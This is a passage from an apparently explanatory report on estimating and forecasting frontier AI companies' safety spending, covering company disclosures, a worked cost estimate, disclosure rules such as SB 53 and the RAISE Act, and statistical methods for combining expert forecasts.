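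The staff move may be easier to check than the July estimate. Amodei (2026) states in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders stationed inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could compare team lists from October and February to see whether the 150 people were still on safety projects. But the access may be narrower than promised. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not granted full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

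Anthropic's draft share prospectus gave the company's compute costs and total R&D expense but not the cost of its safety research. Investors evidently did not insist on a safety budget before buying shares. They put $81 billion into the company when its shares began trading on 19 November, a record according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

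There is no widely reported safety share for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Company documents that reporters have overlooked could contain one, but forecasters should not assume they do.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in August 2024 that the AGI Safety and Alignment team, the company's main group for research on existential risk from AI, had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. Together, that is about 90 percent in less than two years. They did not give the team's size, so it could have grown from 20 people to 38 or from 60 to 114.

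In 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. Most of those people dealt with harmful posts, scams and fake accounts on its social networks, so using this figure for the company's AI safety budget would greatly overstate it.

There is no such figure for xAI, not even a misleading one. The company joined the rocket maker SpaceX in 2026, and the combined business's accounts are unlikely to include one.

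Any of these companies could volunteer a figure. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), for example, invites companies to describe their risk management practices to a panel of independent experts, who consider the answers when evaluating each company's safety efforts. Anthropic replied to the survey. A budget disclosed this way would be public, though still a company's unaudited claim.

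| Developer | Date | Figure | What it is a share or count of | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 20%, pledged | Compute secured to date, over four years | None known; unnamed sources said OpenAI missed it |
| OpenAI | Summer 2024 | At least 20%, pledged | "Computing resources", total and period unclear | None known |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | About 20% overhead | Compute of the work under monitoring | None known |
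| OpenAI | September 2026 | 5–10% moved to safety | Compute, total unclear | None known |
| Anthropic | 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% | AI R&D compute | Company estimate; outside monitoring planned |
| Anthropic | 13–20 July 2026 | About 12% | Probably compute for AI-driven R&D | Company estimate; outside monitoring planned |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Dozens of staff, then more than 100 | People moved; no total given | None known |
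| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | Growth of 39%, then 37% | One team's earlier size, not given | None known |

Most of the rows can't be compared with one another. Only the two July 2026 figures for Anthropic give an actual safety share for a past period, and they cover eight days.

### Estimating spending from outside

An outsider estimating a company's safety spending in dollars usually starts with staff. They get a rough headcount from the names on research papers, job titles on networking sites and accounts from former employees, then multiply it by an average cost per person to get the pay bill. They estimate compute separately, from the company's total R&D compute and the fraction that safety researchers use.

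Counting safety staff by their publications can mislead, because people who write safety papers may spend most of their time on other work, and people who build monitoring systems may never publish. The safety share also depends on whether the denominator is research staff or all employees. The description of Core Memory's interview with Mark Chen, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), refers to OpenAI's research organisation as a 500-person lab. Forty safety researchers would be 8 percent of that lab, but only 1 percent of a company with 4,000 employees.

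Pay varies because companies compete fiercely for well-known researchers and pay them largely in shares. Estimates of total compute are more precise. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, a range that extends only a fifth above and below its midpoint. The fraction of a company's compute that safety teams use is much harder to estimate without the company's help.

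Anthropic's first half of 2026 is the best worked example because its compute bill and a safety share are both public. The estimate covers safety staff and the R&D compute used for safety. It leaves out monitoring of customers' queries, outside testers and information security. The ranges below are rough judgments, each meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Basis |
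|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 250 | 125–500 | Assumption; a count of papers and job titles could refine it |
| Cost per person for six months | $375,000 | $250,000–$560,000 | Assumption |
| R&D compute | $5.9 billion | $4.9–7.1 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate from the prospectus |
| Safety's share of R&D compute | 6% | 3.75–9.6% | Anthropic's figure for one week in July |

The best guess for pay is 250 × $375,000, or about $94 million. The best guess for compute is 6 percent of $5.9 billion, or about $355 million. The total is about $450 million for six months, and compute makes up almost four-fifths of it.

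The error range takes slightly more work. Staff numbers could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and cost per person by a factor of 1.5. When two estimates are multiplied and their errors are independent, the combined factor *F* comes from the separate factors *f*₁ and *f*₂ as follows:

ln *F* = √((ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)²)

For pay, *F* is about 2.2, which gives a range of $42 million to $209 million. For compute, the factors are 1.2 and 1.6, so *F* is about 1.7 and the range is roughly $215 million to $590 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the total is roughly $300 million to $700 million. Adding the two low ends and the two high ends would give too wide a range, $257 million to $799 million, because both estimates are unlikely to be far too low or far too high at once.

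The best guess is 2.6 percent of Anthropic's operating costs, which were about $17 billion for the period, and the range is about 1.8 to 4.1 percent. The whole range is below the 6 percent reported in headlines, mainly because operating costs include far more than R&D compute.

Anthropic's July disclosure, an unaudited figure for one week, makes the estimate far more precise, provided that the week was fairly typical. Without it, an outsider would have to guess the compute share from staffing. If 10 percent of R&D staff work on safety, give or take a factor of 2, and each uses half as much compute as a colleague elsewhere, give or take a factor of 2.5, the best guess for the share is 5 percent, close to Anthropic's figure. But the range for safety compute would run from about $90 million to $950 million, a tenfold spread, compared with less than threefold with the disclosed share.

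None of these ranges accounts for disagreement about what counts as safety. The narrow definition excludes testing, safeguards and monitoring, so the same method could produce a figure well below $300 million even if every input were exact.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models and respond to incidents. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. None of these rules requires them to disclose their safety budget, the number of staff who work on safety or the share of compute they use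 for it.

SB 53 could still affect spending figures. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed a large safety budget might break the law even though it had no duty to publish one. It also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework set a minimum share of spending for safety and the company fell short, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

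That gives a company a reason to leave the number out. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, and argues that developers can prepare one document for the law and another for their real decisions. A company would not have the same legal duty to keep a spending pledge made in the second document. A $1 million penalty would also be small next to the cost of compute and, on the estimate above, equals less than half a day of Anthropic's safety spending.

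New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's law more closely after amendments. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. The framework must describe how a developer handles catastrophic risk, but it does not have to include what the developer spends on doing so.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, which could reveal more. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety framework needs test results, incident records and evidence of who approved what. The auditor needs the safety budget only if the law's definition of the audit covers resources or the company promises them in its framework. An Illinois audit's usefulness for resolving a forecast therefore depends on the audit's exact scope and on whether the public will see the full report or a summary.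 Thezvi worries that even mandatory audits may have no real consequences.

The EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating safety spending. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to have their management bodies oversee the resources, including staff, money and computing power, given to the people responsible for managing serious risks. These resources must be appropriate to the risks, but the code sets no minimum and doesn't require companies to publish the amounts.

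European regulators can ask for information when they check compliance with the AI Act, so they might learn a safety budget that the public never sees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's full code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A panel that relied on European disclosures would have the least information about Meta, whose safety budget is already obscure.

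The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Amodei notes that it also encourages steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. None of these measures is itself a disclosure of spending, so a company could hire the auditor and set up the committee while keeping its safety budget private.

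US securities rules require the most financial detail, but none on safety. A listed company must disclose its total R&D expense. It must also describe its workforce, including the number of employees, where this matters to understanding the business. A new accounting rule will require it to break major expense lines into components such as employee pay in annual accounts for 2027 onwards. Outsiders will then have a reported total for Anthropic's R&D pay instead of a guess, but will still have to guess how much goes to safety staff.

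Companies must disclose other facts if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. Accountants often start by asking whether an amount exceeds about 5 percent of a relevant total. In the worked estimate, Anthropic's safety spending is 2.6 percent of operating costs, which is below that threshold. However, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, warned in 1999 that a small amount can still be material because of what it concerns. An investor could argue that safety spending matters more than its size suggests at a company whose prospectus warns of catastrophe. That argument seems reasonable, but no established rule requires a developer to publish the figure.

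A prospectus can mislead by giving only half the truth, and buyers can sue over a material misstatement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a developer wrote that it "prioritises safety research" while cutting the research budget by half, leaving out the cut might make the statement misleading. A developer takes the least legal risk by saying nothing about safety spending, more by describing it vaguely, and usually the most by giving a number that could turn out to be wrong.

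Forecasts of future spending carry an additional legal risk in an initial public offering. US law gives listed companies some protection for predictions made in good faith, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from it. A company could therefore face more legal risk for promising to devote 20 percent of its spending to safety in its first prospectus than for making the same promise on its blog. This may help explain why few of the public statements about safety spending are accounting figures and many are announcements.

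### Why companies keep the figures private

Companies have commercial reasons to hide how they use compute. A rival who saw safety's weekly share of compute drop from 6 to 3 percent could infer that a large training run had started and a new model was on the way. This is a good reason not to publish weekly figures as they arise, but a much weaker reason not to publish an annual total after a six-month delay, when the rival would probably already know about the model.

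Team lists are also sensitive because competitors could use them to recruit. Core Memory describes OpenAI's research lab as facing constant recruiting raids, and a detailed breakdown of staff and pay would show competitors whom to approach and roughly what to offer. A total for the whole safety department would reveal far less. A company can also publicize a team's growth without disclosing its size, as Google DeepMind did by giving growth rates.

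The security case for withholding information is strongest for details of how protection works. A precise account of where monitoring compute goes could help someone find out which computers hold a model they want to steal, or which requests get checked on a model they want to misuse. Anthropic also wants to protect its methods for training models, and Mathur reports that it plans to move more research into restricted environments for this purpose. A statement that safety took, say, 7 percent of R&D compute last year would put none of this at risk. Anthropic published its July estimate and still held a record share offering two months later, which suggests that publishing one such figure doesn't do obvious commercial damage.

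A further obstacle is that companies lack a common method. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges this and encourages other developers to publish comparable measurements. A company that uses a strict definition will report a lower share than a rival that uses a loose one, and may look worse for being more honest. This gives cautious companies a reason to wait for a shared standard before publishing.

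In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking how R&D spending divides between capital and labour, and how researchers spend their time. They are mainly concerned with how far AI is automating research and whether this speeds up capabilities more than safety, but regular data on researchers' time would also replace one of the weakest guesses in the worked estimate.

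Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more complete system. Companies would log the chip hours, chip type and purpose of all their computing work in a database. They would then adjust for the power of different chips, sort the work into capability and non-capability activities, and publish the totals. The individual entries could stay private, which would address much of the commercial objection.

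Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If this means 6 percent of all compute, auditors could detect a large cut in capability research, which takes 66 percent of compute in their example without a slowdown. But the error would be far too large to measure safety research. On Anthropic's July figures, it would be as large as the entire safety share of R&D compute, so auditors could not tell whether a company had doubled its safety work or abandoned it.

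The rules for sorting work into capability and non-capability activities would create another gap. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather label some harmless work as capability research than let capability research go uncounted. That makes sense for a rule meant to slow AI progress, but it would make the figures too low for a forecast of safety spending. The "non-capability" category would also still include serving customers, so companies would need to report safety separately.

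AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a minimum share of compute for safety research. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that it met the minimum. The company would have to publish all the code and results from that compute, with limited exceptions, so it would have little reason to hide valuable capability research there. This avoids part of the sorting problem, because the auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A list of exceptions is unavoidable, because some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon.

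## How several estimates become one forecast

Developers disclose so little about safety spending that forecasts of it have to rely mostly on experts' judgments, and whoever organises a panel must choose how to combine them. Suppose five experts forecast the share of R&D compute that a developer will use for safety next year, and answer 2, 4, 5, 8 and 30 percent. Five common rules for combining these answers give forecasts from 5 to 9.8 percent, so the choice of rule can nearly double the result.

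### Five rules

The last two columns of the table show what each rule would give if the highest forecast had been 60 percent, or if the lowest had been 0.1 percent. The log-odds formula uses fractions, so 2 percent is 0.02.

| Rule | Formula for forecasts x₁ to xₙ | Result | If the 30 were 60 | If the 2 were 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 9.8% | 15.8% | 9.4% |
| Median | The middle answer in order of size | 5% | 5% | 5% |
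| Trimmed mean | Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 6.3% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| Average in log-odds | 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L is the mean of ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)) | 6.5% | 8.2% | 3.7% |

The mean gives a single high answer a lot of influence. The expert who said 30 contributes 6 of the 9.8 points, and the mean is higher than four of the five forecasts. But if each expert has a one-in-five chance of being exactly right, the expected share is 9.8 percent, and a funder who wants to know how much safety compute to expect on average should use that figure. Real panels produce skewed results like this too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated the annual damage from AI-assisted ransomware attacks on small companies. The mean of its experts' combined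 distribution was higher than the 75th percentile.

The median depends only on the middle of the ranked estimates, so a median of 5 percent stays the same whether the highest estimate is 9, 30 or 90 percent. This is useful if an extreme estimate probably comes from a misread definition, but it is a drawback if the expert who said 30 percent works for the developer and has seen next year's plans.

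The trimmed mean also protects against one extreme answer, but it still uses the distances between the remaining answers. In a panel of five, dropping one answer from each end discards 40 percent of the answers, so trimming makes more sense for a panel of 50 or 300. For a skewed quantity, the answers dropped from the top are much further out than those dropped from the bottom, which is why the trimmed mean here is so far below the ordinary mean.

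The geometric mean works well when experts are as likely to give double the true share as half of it. This is plausible for safety spending, because outsiders build their estimates by multiplying uncertain inputs such as headcount and cost per person. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to very low forecasts. Changing the lowest forecast from 2 to 0.1 percent barely affects the arithmetic mean but nearly halves the geometric mean, and a single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

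Another flaw of the geometric mean is that the combined forecasts for safety and for everything else can add up to less than 100 percent. The same experts' forecasts for the share of compute that does not go to safety would be 98, 96, 95, 92 and 70 percent. Their geometric mean is 89.5 percent, and adding the 6.3 percent for safety gives only 95.8. Averaging in log-odds gives 6.5 and 93.5 percent, which add up to 100. This is the same as computing both geometric means and scaling them up to total 100 percent. For small shares, averaging in log-odds and taking the geometric mean hardly differ.

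Averaging experts' log-odds for a yes-or-no event is also called logarithmic pooling. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), this method gives substantial weight to experts' very low probabilities and typically does better on real data than averaging the probabilities. That is a reason to consider it for a question like the one on Metaculus, but only weak evidence about how best to combine budget shares, which are amounts rather than probabilities.

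Large panels on AI tend to mix rules. LEAP reports medians for amounts, but Murphy and colleagues switch to means when panelists divide 100 percent among scenarios, because medians of shares may not add up to 100 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Suppose three experts divide a developer's safety compute among alignment, testing and monitoring, and their splits are 60/30/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20, 30 and 10 percent, which leaves 40 percent of the compute unassigned. The means are 30, 40 and 30 percent, which add up to 100.

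### What the experts' numbers mean

Experts who give a "best guess" may mean the most likely value (the mode), the median or the mean, and for a skewed quantity these can be far apart. An expert might think a share of 4 percent most likely but consider anything from 1 to 25 percent possible. Murray and colleagues convert answers like these into a distribution whose mean is the lowest value plus four times the mode plus the highest value, all divided by six. For this expert, the mean is (1 + 16 + 25) / 6, or 7 percent. Murray and colleagues warn that experts tend to report modes, and that combining modes directly is statistically unsound because the result doesn't correspond to any feature of the combined distribution.

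Asking experts for medians is safer than asking for means. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) cites experiments in which people who looked at skewed samples estimated the median fairly accurately but placed the mean too close to it. An expert asked for a mean safety share will therefore probably state it too low.

Song and colleagues also find the rule with the best worst-case performance when the organiser doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. They assume only that an additional expert's information is worth no more when the organiser already has more information. The best rule gives the average of *n* experts' medians a weight of 1/*n* and gives the remaining weight to the midpoint of the possible range. For the five-expert panel and a range of 0 to 100 percent, the result is 0.2 × 9.8 + 0.8 × 50, or about 42 percent, which is far from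 what anyone on the panel expects. The rule protects against cases in which a 95 percent share is plausible, but the few public figures already make such a share very unlikely.

Their more useful result concerns surveys that collect only a low and a high value from each expert, leaving the organiser to use the midpoints. With five experts, if each range has at least a 45 percent chance of containing the outcome, using the midpoints gives no better worst-case guarantee than ignoring the experts and answering 50. A range from the 25th to the 75th percentile has a 50 percent chance, so it is already too wide. An organiser should therefore ask for a median alongside any range, as LEAP does.

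### Why the average beats the typical expert

The mean has one mathematical guarantee that the other rules lack. Let x̄ be the mean forecast and *y* the outcome. Any expert's error splits into two parts:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives:

(xᵢ − y)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − y) + (x̄ − y)²

Now average this over all the experts. The middle term vanishes, because the differences between the forecasts and their own mean add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives the identity:

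squared error of the average = mean squared error of the individuals − variance of the forecasts

Suppose the developer's safety share turns out to be 6 percent. The experts' squared errors are 16, 4, 1, 4 and 576, with a mean of 120.2. The variance of their forecasts is 105.8. The difference, 14.4, is the square of the average forecast's error, 9.8 − 6 = 3.8.

The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the experts' mean squared error, whatever the outcome, because the difference between the two is the variance of the forecasts, which can't be negative. Someone who can't tell which expert to trust will therefore do at least as well, in expected squared error, by using the average as by picking an expert at random. A similar result holds for whole probability distributions. Other things being equal, disagreement among the experts improves their averaged forecast, according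 to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024).

The guarantee does not mean that the average will beat most of the experts. In the example, three of the five experts were closer to 6 percent than the average was, and a fourth missed by 4 points, only slightly more than the average's 3.8. The average compares well with the mean individual error because one expert's 24-point miss raised that mean. The median, at 5 percent, missed by 1 point, the same as the best expert.

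The median's squared error, however, can exceed the experts' average squared error. If the outcome had been 30 percent, the median's squared error would have been 625, compared with an average of 513.8 for the individual experts and 408 for the mean forecast. In this panel, the median is closer than the mean only if the outcome is below 7.4 percent. Choosing between them is partly a judgment about whether the expert with the highest estimate knows something the others don't.

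The condition "other things being equal" also matters, because recruiting people with wild opinions adds disagreement without adding accuracy. If the highest expert had said 60 instead of 30 and the outcome was still 6, the variance would have risen from 105.8 to 492.2. The average's squared error would also have risen, from 14.4 to 96, because the average of the individual squared errors would have grown by more than the variance.

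The size of the benefit also depends on how one measures error. Suppose the outcome is 40 percent, so that all five experts were too low. The average still beats the typical expert by 105.8 in squared error, but in plain percentage points both miss by 30.2. *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs* proposes scoring forecasts so that a combined value beats a randomly chosen forecaster's only when the forecasters' values fall on both sides of the outcome. That seems right for safety spending, where experts who lack the same hidden data may well all miss in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error they share.

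### Combining whole distributions

A panel that collects several percentiles from each expert can combine entire distributions. One way is to average the probabilities. If Fᵢ(x) is expert *i*'s probability that the share will be at most *x*, the linear pool is:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

The weights add up to 1 and are usually equal, although an organiser with a record of the experts' past accuracy could use that instead. The alternative is to average the values that the experts give at each probability level, such as all their 25th percentiles. If Qᵢ(p) is the value at level *p*, quantile averaging gives:

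Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

The linear pool and quantile averaging can give very different forecasts. Suppose one expert spreads probability evenly over shares from 2 to 4 percent, and another spreads it evenly from 10 to 14 percent. The linear pool puts half its probability on each range and none between them. Quantile averaging spreads probability evenly from (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 percent to (4 + 14) / 2 = 9 percent, a range to which neither expert gave any probability.

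| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Possible shares | 2–4% and 10–14% | 6–9% |
| Mean | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Chance of a share of at least 10% | 50% | 0% |

A regulator asking whether the developer would reach 10 percent would get very different answers from the two methods. The linear pool seems better here because the experts may hold rival theories, such as that the company will keep a pledge or that it will break it, and one of them is wrong. The linear pool also makes the combined chance of any event the average of the chances the experts give it, which here are 0 and 100 percent.

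The case for quantile averaging is stronger when the experts' distributions overlap. If two experts have bell-shaped distributions centred on 5 and 7 percent, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, quantile averaging gives a bell shape centred on 6 with the same standard deviation. The linear pool has a standard deviation of 1.8, so it is less certain than either expert's forecast. Its variance is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means, so any disagreement between the means widens the forecast. In LEAP, where disagreement accounts for about half of the total variation, the linear pool would be roughly 40 percent wider than the quantile average if the experts' distributions all had the same shape and spread.

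In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always produce forecasts with the same mean, and that averaging quantiles always produces the lower variance. They then compared the methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from a long-running survey of professional forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool (the average of the probabilities) was overconfident and when it was underconfident. They concluded only that quantile averaging was a "viable alternative".

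Later work mostly supports them. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* reports that comparisons in the statistical literature tend to favour quantile averaging. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. *A Kernel Score Perspective* adds a theoretical reason. Under certain conditions, the linear pool is underconfident by an amount that grows with disagreement. Quantile averaging can be more confident without becoming overconfident, though its probabilities are still not perfectly reliable.

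*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that the quantile average can be too narrow if the experts' own ranges are too narrow. It proposes a compromise between the two methods that, under certain assumptions, produces a forecast of intermediate width. The problem with quantile averaging can be worst for extreme outcomes. When *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) used it to combine two well-separated bell curves, both tails of the result were generally thinner than those of the originals.

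The linear pool is the safer default for forecasts of safety spending. The evidence for quantile averaging comes largely from quantities such as inflation, where forecasters regularly see the outcome and can learn how wide their ranges should be. Few experts have had such feedback on a developer's safety share, so their ranges may be much too narrow, and the linear pool at least preserves their disagreement in the combined forecast. It is also the conventional choice, and *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites a 2019 argument that most applications still focus on it.

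Medians can also combine whole distributions. Suppose five experts put the chance of a share below 10 percent at 99, 95, 90, 70 and 5 percent. The linear pool gives 72 percent and the median gives 90 percent. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median of the experts' probabilities gives the same result as taking the median of their quantiles. LEAP does something close to the latter for its headline figures. When experts are independent and individually well calibrated, the median is better calibrated than the linear pool. Experts on safety spending are probably neither, since they read the same few disclosures.

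### Averaging shares or averaging amounts

Sometimes experts forecast a safety budget and a total budget instead of a share. Suppose one expert expects a developer to spend $0.1 billion on safety out of $10 billion, and another expects $1 billion out of $20 billion. Their shares are 1 and 5 percent, which average 3 percent. But dividing their average safety budget, $0.55 billion, by their average total budget, $15 billion, gives 3.7 percent.

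Dividing the average amounts gives more weight to the expert with the larger total:

(10 × 1% + 20 × 5%) / (10 + 20) = 3.7%

If the question asks what share of its budget a company will spend on safety, the organiser should calculate the share each expert's figures imply and then combine the shares. Averaging the safety and total budget forecasts separately, then dividing one average by the other, gives more weight to the expert who expects a bigger budget. There is no good reason for that weighting when both experts are forecasting the same company, because expecting a big budget doesn't make someone a better judge of how the company will divide it.

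When the two lines instead describe two different companies, the industry spends $1.1 billion of its $30 billion on safety, a share of 3.7 percent. The simple average of 3 percent would give the smaller company the same weight as the larger one.

Converting back to dollars causes the same problem. Multiplying the average share of 3 percent by the average total of $15 billion gives a safety budget of $450 million, but the experts' own safety budgets average $550 million. A funder who needs a dollar figure should therefore ask the experts to forecast in dollars. The geometric mean avoids the inconsistency. The geometric means of the safety budgets and the totals are about $320 million and $14.1 billion, and their ratio is 2.2 percent, the same as the geometric mean of 1 and 5 percent. Medians can still be inconsistent in larger panels, because the median safety budget and the median total may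 come from different people.

### The Delphi method

No formula can tell whether the expert who said 30 percent has inside knowledge or counted ordinary product training as safety work. The organiser can find out by asking, and the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a structured way to do so. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. In practice it usually works like this:

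1. The organiser writes the questions and definitions and recruits the panel.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers or keep them.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the answers settle down, the organiser combines the final ones.

Anonymity keeps a famous professor from swaying the others by reputation, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

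*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. It had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study covered 24 risks from AI. For most questions, experts rated only the risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and read the anonymous comments.

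Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' probabilities for each level of harm severity, a method called a linear pool. They took medians of the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of who was vulnerable and who was responsible. The average probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years, if organisations carried on as usual, was 21.5 percent. The 95 percent interval, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, measures how much that average might change with a different sample of experts, not how uncertain the experts were. A reader could easily misread an interval around a safety-spending forecast in the same way.

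The survey's design may also have discouraged experts from changing their answers. To save time, Saeri and colleagues started each new round with the expert's earlier ratings filled in, so leaving them unchanged was easiest. A panel on safety spending has only one or two numbers to ask about, so it could use a blank form each round.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. It differs from standard Delphi mainly in that the experts talk to one another.

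In the first step, *Investigate*, each expert studies the background material and, working alone, gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the outcome lies between the two limits. People asked directly for a 90 percent range are often overconfident, and letting them state their own confidence is meant to reduce this. The organiser can then convert the ranges to the same confidence level. For example, if an expert is 70 percent confident in a range of 3 to 9 percent, with a best guess of 5 percent, a common method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/70, which gives an approximate 90 percent range of 2.4 to 10.1 percent.

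Next, in *Discuss*, the organiser shows the panel its answers and concentrates on the largest disagreements. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends summarising the first round by its medians, so that outliers don't distort the summary. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes the purpose of the discussion as clearing up ambiguous language, encouraging critical thinking and sharing evidence. The aim is not to reach agreement. During this discussion, the invented panel could learn that the expert who said 30 percent had included training that also improves the product. In *Estimate*, everyone answers again in private. If that expert now says 12 percent and the others keep their answers, the mean falls from 9.8 to 6.2 percent while the median stays at 5. Finally, in *Aggregate*, the organiser combines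 the second-round answers.

Murray and colleagues used IDEA for their ransomware model. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds. To combine the estimates, the team simulated a linear pool with equal weights, repeatedly picking one of the nine experts at random and drawing a value for every quantity in the model from that person's distributions. This way, a pessimist's answers are combined only with each other. A panel that forecast both a developer's R&D compute and safety's share of it should also draw both values from the same expert before multiplying them.

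The experts differed greatly in how well they allowed for their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew they were in a minority. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100 percent. A panel may likewise agree more on the share of its budget a developer spends on safety than on the amount, partly because a share can't exceed 100 percent either.

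The ransomware model alone required up to 50 estimates from each person, each with a range and a written reason. Because this is so much work, Murray and colleagues also tried using AI models to simulate experts. For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6 percent of the humans on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. They also disagreed less with one another, so by the squared-error identity, averaging their estimates reduces error less.

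Discussion doesn't always change forecasts much. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney held a three-hour IDEA workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts forecast whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. They chose IDEA because they believed the original Delphi method would push people towards a consensus and create a false sense of certainty. The final answers remained very close to the initial ones, with an R² of 0.9 (a value of 1 would mean that the initial answers predicted the final ones perfectly).

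The workshop's headline forecast was 34 percent, the average of the participants' medians. Its 90 percent interval, 11 to 61 percent, was calculated by averaging the ends of the participants' intervals. This is a form of quantile averaging, so the interval describes a typical participant's uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement among participants. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts averaged 40 percent.

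Convergence alone would not have made the combined forecast more accurate. Suppose all five members of the safety-spending panel had read the first-round results and moved to the mean of 9.8 percent. If the outcome were 6 percent, the mean individual squared error would fall from 120.2 to 14.4 because the variance would fall from 105.8 to zero. The combined forecast would still be 9.8 percent, so its squared error would remain 14.4.

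## Errors that averaging does not remove

Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. Experts on safety spending will also share some errors, and a larger panel doesn't remove those.

### Shared information

Suppose each of *n* experts makes an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average error adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides by *n*²:

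variance of the average error = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding experts shrinks only the term containing *n*. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.51*s*², about the same as the 0.5*s*² from two independent experts. The table shows how many independent experts would match a panel's accuracy at various correlations, and it includes a panel the size of LEAP's.

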